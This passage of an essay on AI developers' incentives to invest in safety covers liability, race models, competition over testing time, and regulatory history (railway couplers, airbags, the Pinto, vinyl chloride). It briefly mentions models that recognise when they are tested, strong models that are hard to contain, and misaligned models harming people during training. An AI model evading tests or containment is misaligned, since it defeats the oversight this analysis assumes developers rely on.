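For larger disasters, the strongest argument that companies will protect themselves is that their owners have a valuable business to lose. They would lose the company's future profits as well as the cash and buildings that a court could seize. The $1 trillion in the example already includes those profits. If the developer counted only $200 billion of assets, the measure would be worth $1 billion to it instead of $5 billion. Founders may also think the market undervalues their company. If they expect it to be worth $4 trillion soon, the measure is worth $20 billion to them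 and they will buy it.

This wish to survive can even make companies too careful. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company takes more care than is efficient if accidents are the main threat to its survival. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes even less care than it would because of the judgment-proof problem alone, since spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Alphabet is very profitable, so it can focus on the threat from accidents. OpenAI is still years from making a profit, so running out of money may be the bigger threat. Studies that Trout cites find that companies with thin profit margins have less safe products or more injuries at work, although there could be other reasons for that.

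Fear of losing its reputation gives a company the most additional reason to prevent failures it would survive. If a break-in did $1 billion of harm but drove away customers worth $50 billion, the developer would have more than enough reason to prevent it. In the $5 trillion disaster, damage to its reputation would add nothing to the developer's losses, because it would already have lost everything. Concern for reputation can still help prevent large disasters if the same measure also prevents small failures. A monitor that stops a model from deleting a customer's files might also stop it from attacking a power grid, and the developer will pay for the monitor to keep the customer. But customers would rarely notice the benefits of a data centre designed to keep out the most capable states, so concern for reputation gives the developer less reason to build one.

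The leaders of AI companies would also die in the worst disasters, which could make them much more willing to pay for protection. If the disaster in the example would kill everyone, and the founder owns 5% of the company, that stake is worth $50 billion. Buying the measure leaves the company $5 billion worse off on average. The founder's share of that loss is $250 million, but the founder's chance of dying in the disaster falls from 1% to 0.5%. Most people with $50 billion would probably give up half a percent of it for that. But as Weil told AXRP, killing yourself does not feel as bad to you as killing eight billion people and all future civilisation should. The founder would therefore still refuse many costlier measures that humanity as a whole would want.

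Self-preservation is also a much weaker motive when a disaster would leave most people alive. A pandemic that killed one person in a thousand would kill eight million people, but the measure would reduce the founder's own risk of death by only five in a million.

None of these motives works on leaders who don't take the danger seriously. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many startups, and notes that people often treat very small probabilities as zero. Managers also tend to stay in their jobs for only a few years, and they are judged on quarterly results. If the 1% risk is spread evenly over 20 years, an executive who stays for four will be in charge for only a fifth of that risk. The measure prevents about $1 billion of the company's expected losses in those four years, but its full $10 billion cost counts against the executive's results.

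## How competition affects spending on safety

A developer that delays a model for extra tests loses a few weeks of sales. If it has a close rival, it may also lose customers permanently. This risk increases the safety tax by an amount that depends on what the rival does, so companies can push each other into taking fewer precautions than any of them would take alone.

### Racing to the precipice

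*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's s, which is the probability that the project succeeds rather than ending in disaster.

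A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the stronger company chose complete safety, its score would be −0.2, and the weaker one could beat it with a safety level just under 0.7. The two would then take turns cutting precautions until the stronger company's safety reached 0.3. Its score would then be 0.5, which the weaker company could match only by taking no precautions. The stronger company would win, and the chance of disaster would be 70%.

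In general, the winner's safety is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the weaker company had a capability of 0.75, the gap would be only 0.05 and the chance of disaster 95%. If the gap stayed at 0.3 but enmity fell to 0.5, the winner's safety would rise to 0.6. The weaker company could win by lowering its own safety to 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because it values a 30% chance of its own success the same as a 60% chance of its rival's, which matters half as much to it. If enmity were 0.3 or less, the winner could choose complete safety and still win.

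The model also covers teams that know less. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the danger here mainly by making a close race more likely. The average gap between the top two teams falls from a third when there are two teams to a sixth when there are five.

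The surprising result is that companies are safest when they don't know how capable any of them is, including themselves. A company might cut safety to protect a narrow lead if it knows a rival is just behind, or because taking risks is its only way to win if it knows it is weak. Without that knowledge, it has to choose for the average case, in which a small cut in safety is less likely to decide the race.

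The race can also be safer when skill matters more. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, skipping precautions helps a team relatively little. With two teams, full enmity and full information, this lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumptions that the teams choose only once, the first AI decides the outcome, and no customer or court punishes carelessness. Real developers release new models every few months and can respond to each other, which gives them more reason to be careful.

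### When restraint pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would lead competing companies to be careful. Suppose a company expects these profits, in billions of dollars, and its rival faces the same choice:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company rushes | 12 | 4 |

The company earns $2 billion more by rushing, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both rush and earn $4 billion each. If both had been careful, they would have earned $10 billion each.

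Now suppose customers switch easily to a better product, so that rushing ahead of a careful rival earns only $8 billion. The company then does best by copying its rival. If p is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful earns 10p + 2(1 − p) on average and rushing earns 8p + 4(1 − p). Being careful earns more on average if p is above 50%. If the company would earn $3 billion instead of $2 billion when it is careful and its rival rushes, p only has to be above one-third. A penalty can make care the better choice whatever the rival does, as a $3 billion fine for rushing would in the original table.

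Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of being first may be weak in AI, since later companies can copy research and learn what customers want. The race may also never end, in which case a company that rushes this year can expect its rivals to rush next year.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the more capable company gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both businesses becomes possible. For example, each company's profits might grow by 20% a year if both raced and 10% a year if both kept to the pace of safety research. If racing brought a constant risk of disaster, both would be better off at the slower pace when that risk was above about 10% a year. Below that, they would rather race,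 even if each could be sure that the other would slow down.

When the risk is high enough, racing stops being stable, because the leader can reduce the danger to itself by pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. In a middle range of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and what the companies do depends on what they expect of each other. But these companies count only their own lost profits, so, as with the trillion-dollar developer, a risk that is far too high for everyone else may still be worth taking for them.

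### Cheaper computing power

Cheaper computing power lets a company buy more safety, but it also lets the company build a more dangerous model. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), each company divides its compute between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety. If it uses X_p for performance and X_s for safety, then

performance: p = B × X_p^β

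safety: s = A × X_s^α ÷ p^θ

Here s is the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive the company is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute. The model represents the safety tax with θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

Jensen and colleagues found that when companies are identical, more expensive compute makes the world safer if θ is greater than α/β, and less safe if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a fall in prices leads a company to buy four times as much compute for both safety and performance. Its performance doubles, and the extra safety work doubles its odds of avoiding disaster. But if θ is 2, the better performance divides those odds by four, which halves them overall. A company that had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of nine to one, now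 has about an 82% chance. If θ is 0.5, its chance rises from 90% to about 93%.

Researchers know much less about how safety grows with compute than about how performance does. The cost of Anthropic's filters has fallen, which suggests that θ may be low for blocking questions about weapons. But OpenAI has had difficulty containing its strongest models, which suggests that θ may be high for control measures.

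Compute prices can also differ between companies. A company with far cheaper compute than its rivals can win easily and spend heavily on safety. But a small advantage can make things less safe, because the rivals may cut corners on safety to catch up. Even a discount for the more cautious company can do this. If that company is more cautious because it thinks safety is harder to achieve, the discount reliably helps only when its rivals think safety is trivially easy, and only in the version of the model where the winner alone can cause a disaster. If it is more cautious because it has more to lose from a disaster, giving the discount to the less cautious company is often better, since that company would otherwise cut more corners to compete. The team checked these results by computer for many sets of numbers but did not prove them. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI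 safety tax*, Jensen suggests that discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work better.

Competition matters less when safety measures add little to a company's costs. The forum post *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, very safe systems only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much, the company's total costs rise by 9%, so a rival gains little by leaving out the protection. However, the company has to know in advance which tasks could lead to catastrophe.

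### Should a cautious company keep pace?

Some people who fear powerful AI still think a cautious company should build it. They argue that other companies will build it anyway, that the cautious company would do so more safely, and that it can influence the others only if it stays near the front. They conclude that it should keep up, even if that means spending less on safety than it would like.

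Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic has tried to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds that when many companies can build powerful AI, the risks depend heavily on how they build it.

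Suppose a careless company will lead the race if a cautious one stays out, with a 10% chance of disaster. If the cautious company joins, each is equally likely to lead, and both have to hurry. The chance of disaster if the cautious company leads is then 6%, instead of the 3% it would be if the company took its time. The chance if the careless company leads rises to 12%. The average is 9%, so the cautious company has reduced the risk by joining. If the careless company's risk had risen to 16%, the average would be 11%, and the cautious company should have stayed out.

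The argument works only if the cautious company is safer while it is racing, not just in its plans. In the race between the companies with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the winner would have chosen complete safety if it had been alone, so a company's intentions are weak evidence of what it will do under pressure. The disputed security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic give little reason to think that either is much safer from theft than the other.

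A company's lead over its rivals improves safety only if the company is willing to use some of it for safety work. A company six months ahead can spend several of those months on testing, but one that is two weeks ahead can spend only two weeks. A thief who copies the company's model weights can erase the lead overnight. But pausing for safety work may shrink the lead less than companies fear. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that a follower advances partly by learning from the leader. As the gap closes there is less left to learn, so a rival six months behind may take longer than six months to catch up with a leader that pauses.

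The third condition is that the company's speed does not make its rivals go much faster. A better model gives rivals something to copy and investors a reason to fund those rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that faster development leaves researchers less time to study models at each level of capability before more dangerous ones arrive.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence that people speed up when their rivals do. In the experiment, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

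In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players were about as reckless when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but their opponent's last move did. Among tied players who had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and the setback hit only the player who took the risk. For both reasons, the experiment is at best suggestive about companies that endanger everyone.

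Even when a rival is certain to race, joining in may be a mistake. In a simple game from *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), a player loses 1 by building AI, everyone loses 10 in a disaster, and a player who builds alone and avoids disaster takes 10 from the other. Building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never better if it is above 90%. In between, each player should do whatever the other does. In another of Grace's examples, the rival spends everything on speed and a misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, yet the best choice is still to spend everything on safety. Half the benefit of the safety work there reaches the rival, which is worth more than a better chance of winning. The numbers are invented, and the result could change if the rival ignored the research.

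Every company can also believe that it is the cautious one. If three developers each think they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, but all three have the same reason to speed up. A company that is behind can say it needs to catch up to have any influence, and a company that is ahead can say it must stay there. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would suit Anthropic well, though that doesn't make Amodei wrong. A company that means to use its lead for safety could make that intention more believable by announcing in advance how large a lead it would use and for what.

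By September, Amodei had changed position, concluding that investing in safety while building quickly was not enough and that developers had to slow down so their precautions could catch up. The case for keeping pace with a rival is strongest when the rival is much more reckless and would go just as fast even if the company slowed down, and it is weak when the companies have similar safeguards and watch each other's releases closely.

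### Restraint that nobody can check

Suppose two developers promise each other to reach SL4 before training their next models. Each could save a billion dollars by quietly doing less, and the other would have no good way to find out. Unlike a delayed release, who has access to the weights isn't visible to rivals. A developer could publish every detail of its defences to prove its honesty, but that would also help thieves steal the weights.

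This matters even if most companies are honest. In one version of the table, a company should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be careful too. Suppose the company is 80% sure that its rival will promise to be careful, but thinks companies keep only half of such promises. It then puts the chance of a careful rival at 40%, so it rushes, and the rival may be making the same calculation.

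Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is also harder to sustain when a company can hide its internal progress until it releases a model, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result, that information makes races more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose only once and can use information only to work out how much safety to give up. When companies meet repeatedly, they can also use information to make their own restraint depend on their rivals' restraint.

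In Gan's model, a pause agreed between two countries can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. This becomes harder as computing power grows, because a secret project needs less time to reach the level at which everyone else stopped. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last about 19 months.

Outsiders know little about what developers do internally. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that companies have often not deployed internal safeguards (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). If they are right, a developer that uses such safeguards has good reason to suspect that its rivals don't. Racing can make this problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it encourages secrecy and makes it harder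 for rivals to cooperate on safety research.

Independent assessors inside the companies could confirm that a safeguard exists without publishing how it works. Anthropic pledged to give such assessors the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, including METR, but Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about the science of testing and the testers' independence. Until assessors can check security properly, competition will probably hurt the least visible precautions most.

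### Shorter tests and longer pauses

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting much less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Many had to share a single connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side"; those who complain about having too little time may get no access next time.

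Competition would have this effect, but the report does not give the number of testers or companies it covers, and competition is not the only possible cause. Tests have become more expensive as models have improved. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds such tests, said that a realistic hacking test might require buying details of unknown software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Models have also learned to recognise tests, so even a long testing period may reveal less than it once did.

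The time before release may matter less if testing starts earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model could do harm during training, long before release. In September OpenAI said it would let outside groups test models during training. At the time, it had named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Apollo was among the four groups that signed agreements in November. OpenAI did this voluntarily and after Anthropic's pledge, which is some evidence for Amodei's "race to the top".

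OpenAI's pause in training in the summer of 2026 is the best evidence against the simple view that competition prevents AI companies from accepting any delay. The company stopped after the break-in at Hugging Face, when continuing might have driven away customers and brought in regulators. The pause shows that a developer in a close race will accept some delay when the danger to its own business is obvious. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would accept a delay of several months to prevent harm that would fall mainly on other people.

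## Railways, cars and chemicals: how industries resisted safety costs

Railway companies, carmakers and chemical manufacturers have all fought safety measures that would mainly have protected other people. They usually claimed that the measures would cost too much, and they were often wrong. Some of their other objections had more merit, and the most famous story about them, the story of the Ford Pinto, is partly a myth.

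### Couplers and air brakes

For much of the nineteenth century, American railway workers joined freight cars with a loose iron link and a pin. A worker stood between two cars as they rolled together, guided the link into its socket and dropped the pin through it. Many lost fingers or hands, and some died. Brakemen slowed the train by walking along the roofs and turning a wheel on each car.

George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869, and in 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that locked by itself when two cars met. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* describes how Westinghouse struggled to persuade railway officials that air could stop a train. By 1880, American railways had put the automatic version of his brake on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars. But long freight trains needed a different design, and Westinghouse did not have one until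 about 1887.

The railway companies would have to pay for better brakes and couplers, and most of the safety benefit would go to their workers. Injured workers rarely won much in court, because judges generally held that the workers had accepted the risks of the job. But the companies had something to gain too, because the equipment also made railways more productive, as *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* points out.

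One obstacle was that a railway would get little benefit from buying automatic couplers until other railways bought them too. Railways carried each other's cars, and an automatic coupler protects a worker only if the next car has a matching one. If a quarter of all cars have automatic couplers and the cars mix at random, the chance that two neighbouring cars both have them is a quarter of a quarter, or about 6%. By 1893 about a quarter of American railway equipment had automatic couplers, yet coupling injuries were still rising.

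The railway companies objected to the cost of refitting more than a million freight cars, and to a law that might require the wrong design while inventors were still improving theirs. The second objection was reasonable until the late 1880s, when the industry's own technical body, the Master Car Builders' Association, chose the Janney type as its standard. The companies argued more about designs and deadlines than about a forecast of the total cost, so there is less to check against actual costs than in the chemical industry's case.

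According to the federal railway regulator, 433 workers died and 11,277 were injured coupling cars in the year to June 1893. That March, Congress had passed the Safety Appliance Act, which the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* describes as the first substantive federal railway safety law. It required automatic couplers, and enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control a train without hand brakes. The law's text, U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, gave the companies until January 1898, and the regulator later extended the deadline to August 1900. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) treats the long wait as proof of the industry's power. The industry's power was probably part of the reason, but refitting a million cars would have taken years anyway.

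By the year to June 1902, coupling deaths had fallen to 167 and injuries to 2,864, although the railways employed over a third more people. The death rate from coupling fell from about 50 per 100,000 employees to 14. Total accident deaths among railway workers did not fall, because traffic was growing and the law did not address many other dangers.

Some companies met the letter of the law without making the work safe. PastPaperHero's *Johnson v. S. Pac. Co., 196 U.S. 1 (1904)*, a summary of a Supreme Court case, describes how Johnson, a worker in Utah, had to join a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but of different makes that would not lock together. Johnson lost a hand when he went between them to join them manually. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour, holding that the couplers had to work with each other.

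The final deadline came 27 years after Janney's patent and about 13 years after both devices were ready for freight trains. The law forced companies to spend money, but it also made the spending more worthwhile, since each company could now expect the others to fit matching couplers. A law can give the same assurance to AI developers that would accept a safeguard if they knew their rivals had to accept it too.

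### Does safety sell?

In 1956 Ford tried to sell cars on safety. Every new Ford had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce injuries to the driver's chest, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and people in the industry joked that Ford had sold safety while Chevrolet sold cars. For years, executives cited the campaign as proof that customers would not pay for safety.

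The sales figures do not support that conclusion. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955, by roughly 250,000 cars, and its lead shrank to about 160,000 in 1956. The whole market was down, and Chevrolet had a popular new engine, so one year's sales do not show whether Ford would have done better or worse without the campaign. The demand for seat belts is also disputed, with estimates ranging from 2% of Ford buyers to about one in seven.

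New American cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but most people did not wear them. So in 1969 the government proposed requiring *passive restraints*, which protect people who do nothing, and the obvious candidate was the airbag. Carmakers would have to redesign their cars and then try to recover the cost from buyers. They argued that airbags were expensive and unreliable, that customers did not want them, and that an inflating bag could injure a child sitting too close. Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, who ran Ford, met President Nixon in 1971 to complain about safety rules.

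The government changed its mind repeatedly. It first let carmakers postpone airbags if they fitted a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the device so much that in 1974 Congress barred the government from requiring it. The transport secretary dropped the plan for compulsory passive restraints (airbags or automatic belts) in 1976, the next secretary revived it in 1977, and the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981. By then carmakers planned to meet the rule in almost all their cars with automatic belts, many of which people could unfasten and leave off, so the safety agency concluded that the rule might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion.

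The insurance company State Farm sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because, if detachable belts were the problem, it should at least have considered requiring airbags. The court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" for nearly a decade. It sent the matter back to the agency without ordering airbags. A new rule in 1984 phased in passive restraints, and a 1991 law required airbags in all new cars from September 1997, 28 years after the first proposal.

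The carmakers were wrong that airbags would not work, but they were right about some of the difficulties. In 1977 the government predicted that passive restraints would save about 12,000 lives a year. Later official estimates for frontal airbags are below 3,000, partly because many more people now wear belts. Early airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children, a danger General Motors had warned of in the 1970s. Some extra years of testing could have been worthwhile, but most of the 28 years went on political and legal argument.

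### The Ford Pinto memo

The Pinto, a small car that Ford launched in 1970, is the most famous example of a company putting a price on its customers' lives. The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford's famous calculation was not about whether to fix the Pinto's fuel tank, as the popular version of the story claims. In that version, Ford knew that the tank could catch fire when another car hit the Pinto from behind, calculated that compensating the victims would cost less than an $11 repair to each car, and left the tank as it was.

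In a Ford memo, two employees considered a change that would cost $11 per vehicle, or about $137 million for 12.5 million vehicles. They estimated that it would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires, which they valued at $200,000, $67,000 and $700 each. The total benefit was about $49.5 million, much less than the cost.

But they wrote the memo in 1973, when the Pinto was already on sale, for regulators who were considering a rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The 12.5 million vehicles were the whole industry's, and the $200,000 figure came from the government's own safety agency. The memo compared costs and benefits for society. It did not estimate what Ford would have to pay victims, and it did not cover rear-end collisions.

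Schwartz did not fully clear Ford. In a civil case over one fatal fire, the jury heard evidence that Ford had known from crash tests that the tank was vulnerable and had passed over several possible fixes costing less than $10 a car. Ford recalled the Pinto in 1978. Two years later, it stood trial in Indiana for reckless homicide after three young women died in another fire. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote that year that steady hostile publicity preceded the trial, which was moved to another town because of the risk of local prejudice. The jury acquitted Ford.

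Federal investigators knew of 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires, while a famous magazine article had claimed at least 500. Schwartz found that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars, though it had a worse record for rear-end fires. The case is good evidence that a carmaker may turn down a cheap safety improvement, but the memo does not show that companies weigh the cost of repairs against payouts for deaths.

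### The vinyl chloride limit

Vinyl chloride is a gas that manufacturers turn into PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and vinyl records. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich told the US government that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver. At most about 30 people a year got this rare cancer. By May, the industry had 13 known deaths from it.

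The companies had already received warnings. In *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted that Dow Chemical recommended a limit of 50 parts per million (ppm) in 1961, but the rest of the industry kept its limit of 500. In January 1973 the companies learned that European researchers had found liver tumours in rats exposed to 250 ppm, and they kept this confidential for months. The court described the industry's record as "a course of continued procrastination".

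The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, imposed an emergency limit of 50 ppm on vinyl chloride in April 1974. Days later, an industry-funded study found the same liver cancer in mice exposed at that level. OSHA then proposed to ban any detectable exposure, but in October it settled on an average of 1 ppm over an eight-hour shift. Manufacturers would have to pay for tighter seals, better ventilation and safer ways to clean their reactors, since workers often climbed inside to chip off the residue. The limit would mainly benefit about 6,500 people who made vinyl chloride and PVC.

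The industry argued that nobody had shown low exposures to be harmful, and that the proposed limit was impossible to meet. Rolman (1974), in *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High*, quoted a vice president of the manufacturer Tenneco, who expected to need two to three years and at least $10 million just to reduce exposures to five times the proposed limit. A representative of Hooker Chemical testified that its plants could not operate under the proposal and predicted at least 50,000 lost jobs, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Quote*. The industry's most alarming figure, 2.2 million lost jobs, was an estimate of what would happen if all manufacturing with vinyl chloride stopped, which OSHA had not proposed.

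OSHA's own consultant, the firm Foster D. Snell, largely agreed with the companies. It estimated that cutting exposure to between 2 and 5 ppm would raise the price of vinyl chloride from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound, an increase of about 4%. Eliminating detectable exposure, if that was possible at all, would raise the price to 12.71 cents, an increase of more than 70%. The consultant got most of its information by visiting the companies.

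The manufacturers sued and lost. The court told them to have "more faith in their own technological potentialities". They had also called the 50 ppm limit impossible, but then made great improvements within weeks. Goodrich cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in about half a year. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* observed that the judges dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could meet the limit. The judges did have a good answer, because the rule let companies give workers respirators wherever engineering could not lower the level enough.

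The companies complied within 18 months. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, put the actual cost at between $228 million and $278 million, roughly a quarter of the most credible forecast, the consultant's estimate of about $1 billion. Most of the work was ordinary, such as fixing leaks and automating processes. But within a year of the rule, one company had also begun selling a new process that removed leftover vinyl chloride from PVC and improved production as well as safety. The industry lost a little capacity and its costs rose, but the predicted wave of closures did not happen.

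The industry took 13 years to get from Dow's recommendation to a limit of 50 ppm, then less than two years to reach 1 ppm, so it spent much longer deciding whether to act than it needed to solve the problem.

### How accurate are cost forecasts?

Vinyl chloride is an extreme case, but forecasts of the cost of safety and environmental rules do tend to be too high. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later costs for 28 rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. Most of the rules were American. The forecasts came from the regulators, who had less reason than the companies to exaggerate costs.

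The total can be misleading, however. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $1 million each on filters, or $100 million in all. Only 50 factories comply, so the public gets half the expected protection. Each filter costs $1.5 million, which brings the total to $75 million. The total is lower than forecast, even though every factory that complied spent 50% more than expected.

The 1999 version of *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* compares forecast costs with later figures for 25 rules, including the cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution removed. It counts a forecast as accurate if it was within 25% of the later figure. For the 19 rules made by OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency, the forecast cost per unit was too high six times, too low six times and accurate seven times. Forecasts for these two agencies' rules therefore did not generally overstate the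 cost of a given amount of protection.

The examples below come from that study and from the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Rule | Forecast cost | Later cost | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion | $228–278 million | Better production methods |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills bought modern machines to compete with foreign firms |
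| Lead in recycling smelters, 1978 | $150 million of equipment | At most $20 million by 1994 | Most smelters did not install the equipment |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year | Foundries switched to safer resins |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Slightly more | Many hospitals did more than the rule required |
| Monitoring of industrial waste water in Ontario, 1988 | C$43.6 million | C$50.9 million | Errors in individual industries largely cancelled out |

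The low cost of the lead rule is misleading. The smelters relied mainly on respirators and washing, and in 1994 the air in most of them still contained more lead than even the old limit allowed. A rule on coke ovens in steelworks had a similar result. A consultant expected three steel companies to spend about $91 million, but they spent between $5 million and $7 million, largely because they did not fully comply.

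Some cost forecasts were much too low. When the government banned the pesticide aldicarb, it correctly predicted which substitutes potato farmers would use but overestimated how well they would work. A virus may then have destroyed more than $100 million worth of potatoes. A rule requiring an extra brake light on cars cost about twice its forecast. Harrington and colleagues left that rule out of their count because they were studying environmental and workplace rules.

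Comparisons of actual costs with industry's own forecasts are rarer, but they suggest that industry overestimates more than regulators do. In 1994 California's air regulator predicted that a type of low-emission car would cost an extra $114 to make, while the car industry predicted $788. The regulator's later survey found that the actual extra cost was $83. A 1980 consultants' study of pollution equipment also found that industry overestimated costs by somewhat more than the Environmental Protection Agency did, though the study used broad industry totals that are hard to interpret.

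The most striking comparisons of forecast and actual costs can exaggerate how wrong industry was. In the debate over acid rain, industry forecast that removing a ton of sulphur dioxide would cost as much as $1,500. Permits to emit a ton later sold for about $150, but the two figures did not measure the same thing. An economist who matched forecasts and prices more carefully compared a forecast of $250 with a price of about $125, which means the forecast was too high by a factor of two rather than ten.

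Cost forecasts can come out high even when companies are honest. Before a rule is final, a company has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to comply, so it quotes the price of equipment already on the market. Regulators often rely on those figures, and may prefer a high estimate that will survive a court challenge. Companies also complain loudly when a regulator's estimate is too low, but few people have a reason to correct one that is too high.

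A company's cost forecast can also be accurate when it is made but outdated by the time the rule takes effect. The first official estimates of the cost of giving up CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, turned out to be too high overall. But chemical companies spent the two years after those estimates searching intensively for substitutes. If governments had banned the gases at once, the cost might have been close to the original forecast.

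### Famous cases are a selected sample

People remember the warnings that turned out to be absurd. In one case that Harrington and colleagues mention, officials expected a limit on a chemical in beef to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. The farmers took precautions, and only three were destroyed. The Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site, collects industry warnings of this kind on pages such as *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*. Such a collection can show that industries sometimes give false warnings, but not how often, since nobody would add a warning that came true.

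Governments also tend to drop the most expensive proposals, so nobody learns what they would have cost. Suppose companies call each of 100 proposed rules ruinous and are right about 40 of them. If the government abandons those 40 and adopts the rest, a historian who studies only the adopted rules will find the companies were wrong every time.

Academic samples have related problems. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 study used market incentives such as tradable permits, though such rules were a tiny share of all regulation. Regulators overestimated the costs of seven of those eight. Rules of this kind let companies find cheap solutions, and they also produce prices that economists can easily study. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) calls the older evidence of overestimates "largely suggestive". Researchers mostly study rules for which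 data happen to exist, especially rules for power stations, and reviews often count the same rules. The paper's firmer finding is that for nearly 70% of the 13 rules it examined, companies complied in ways substantially different from what the government had expected.

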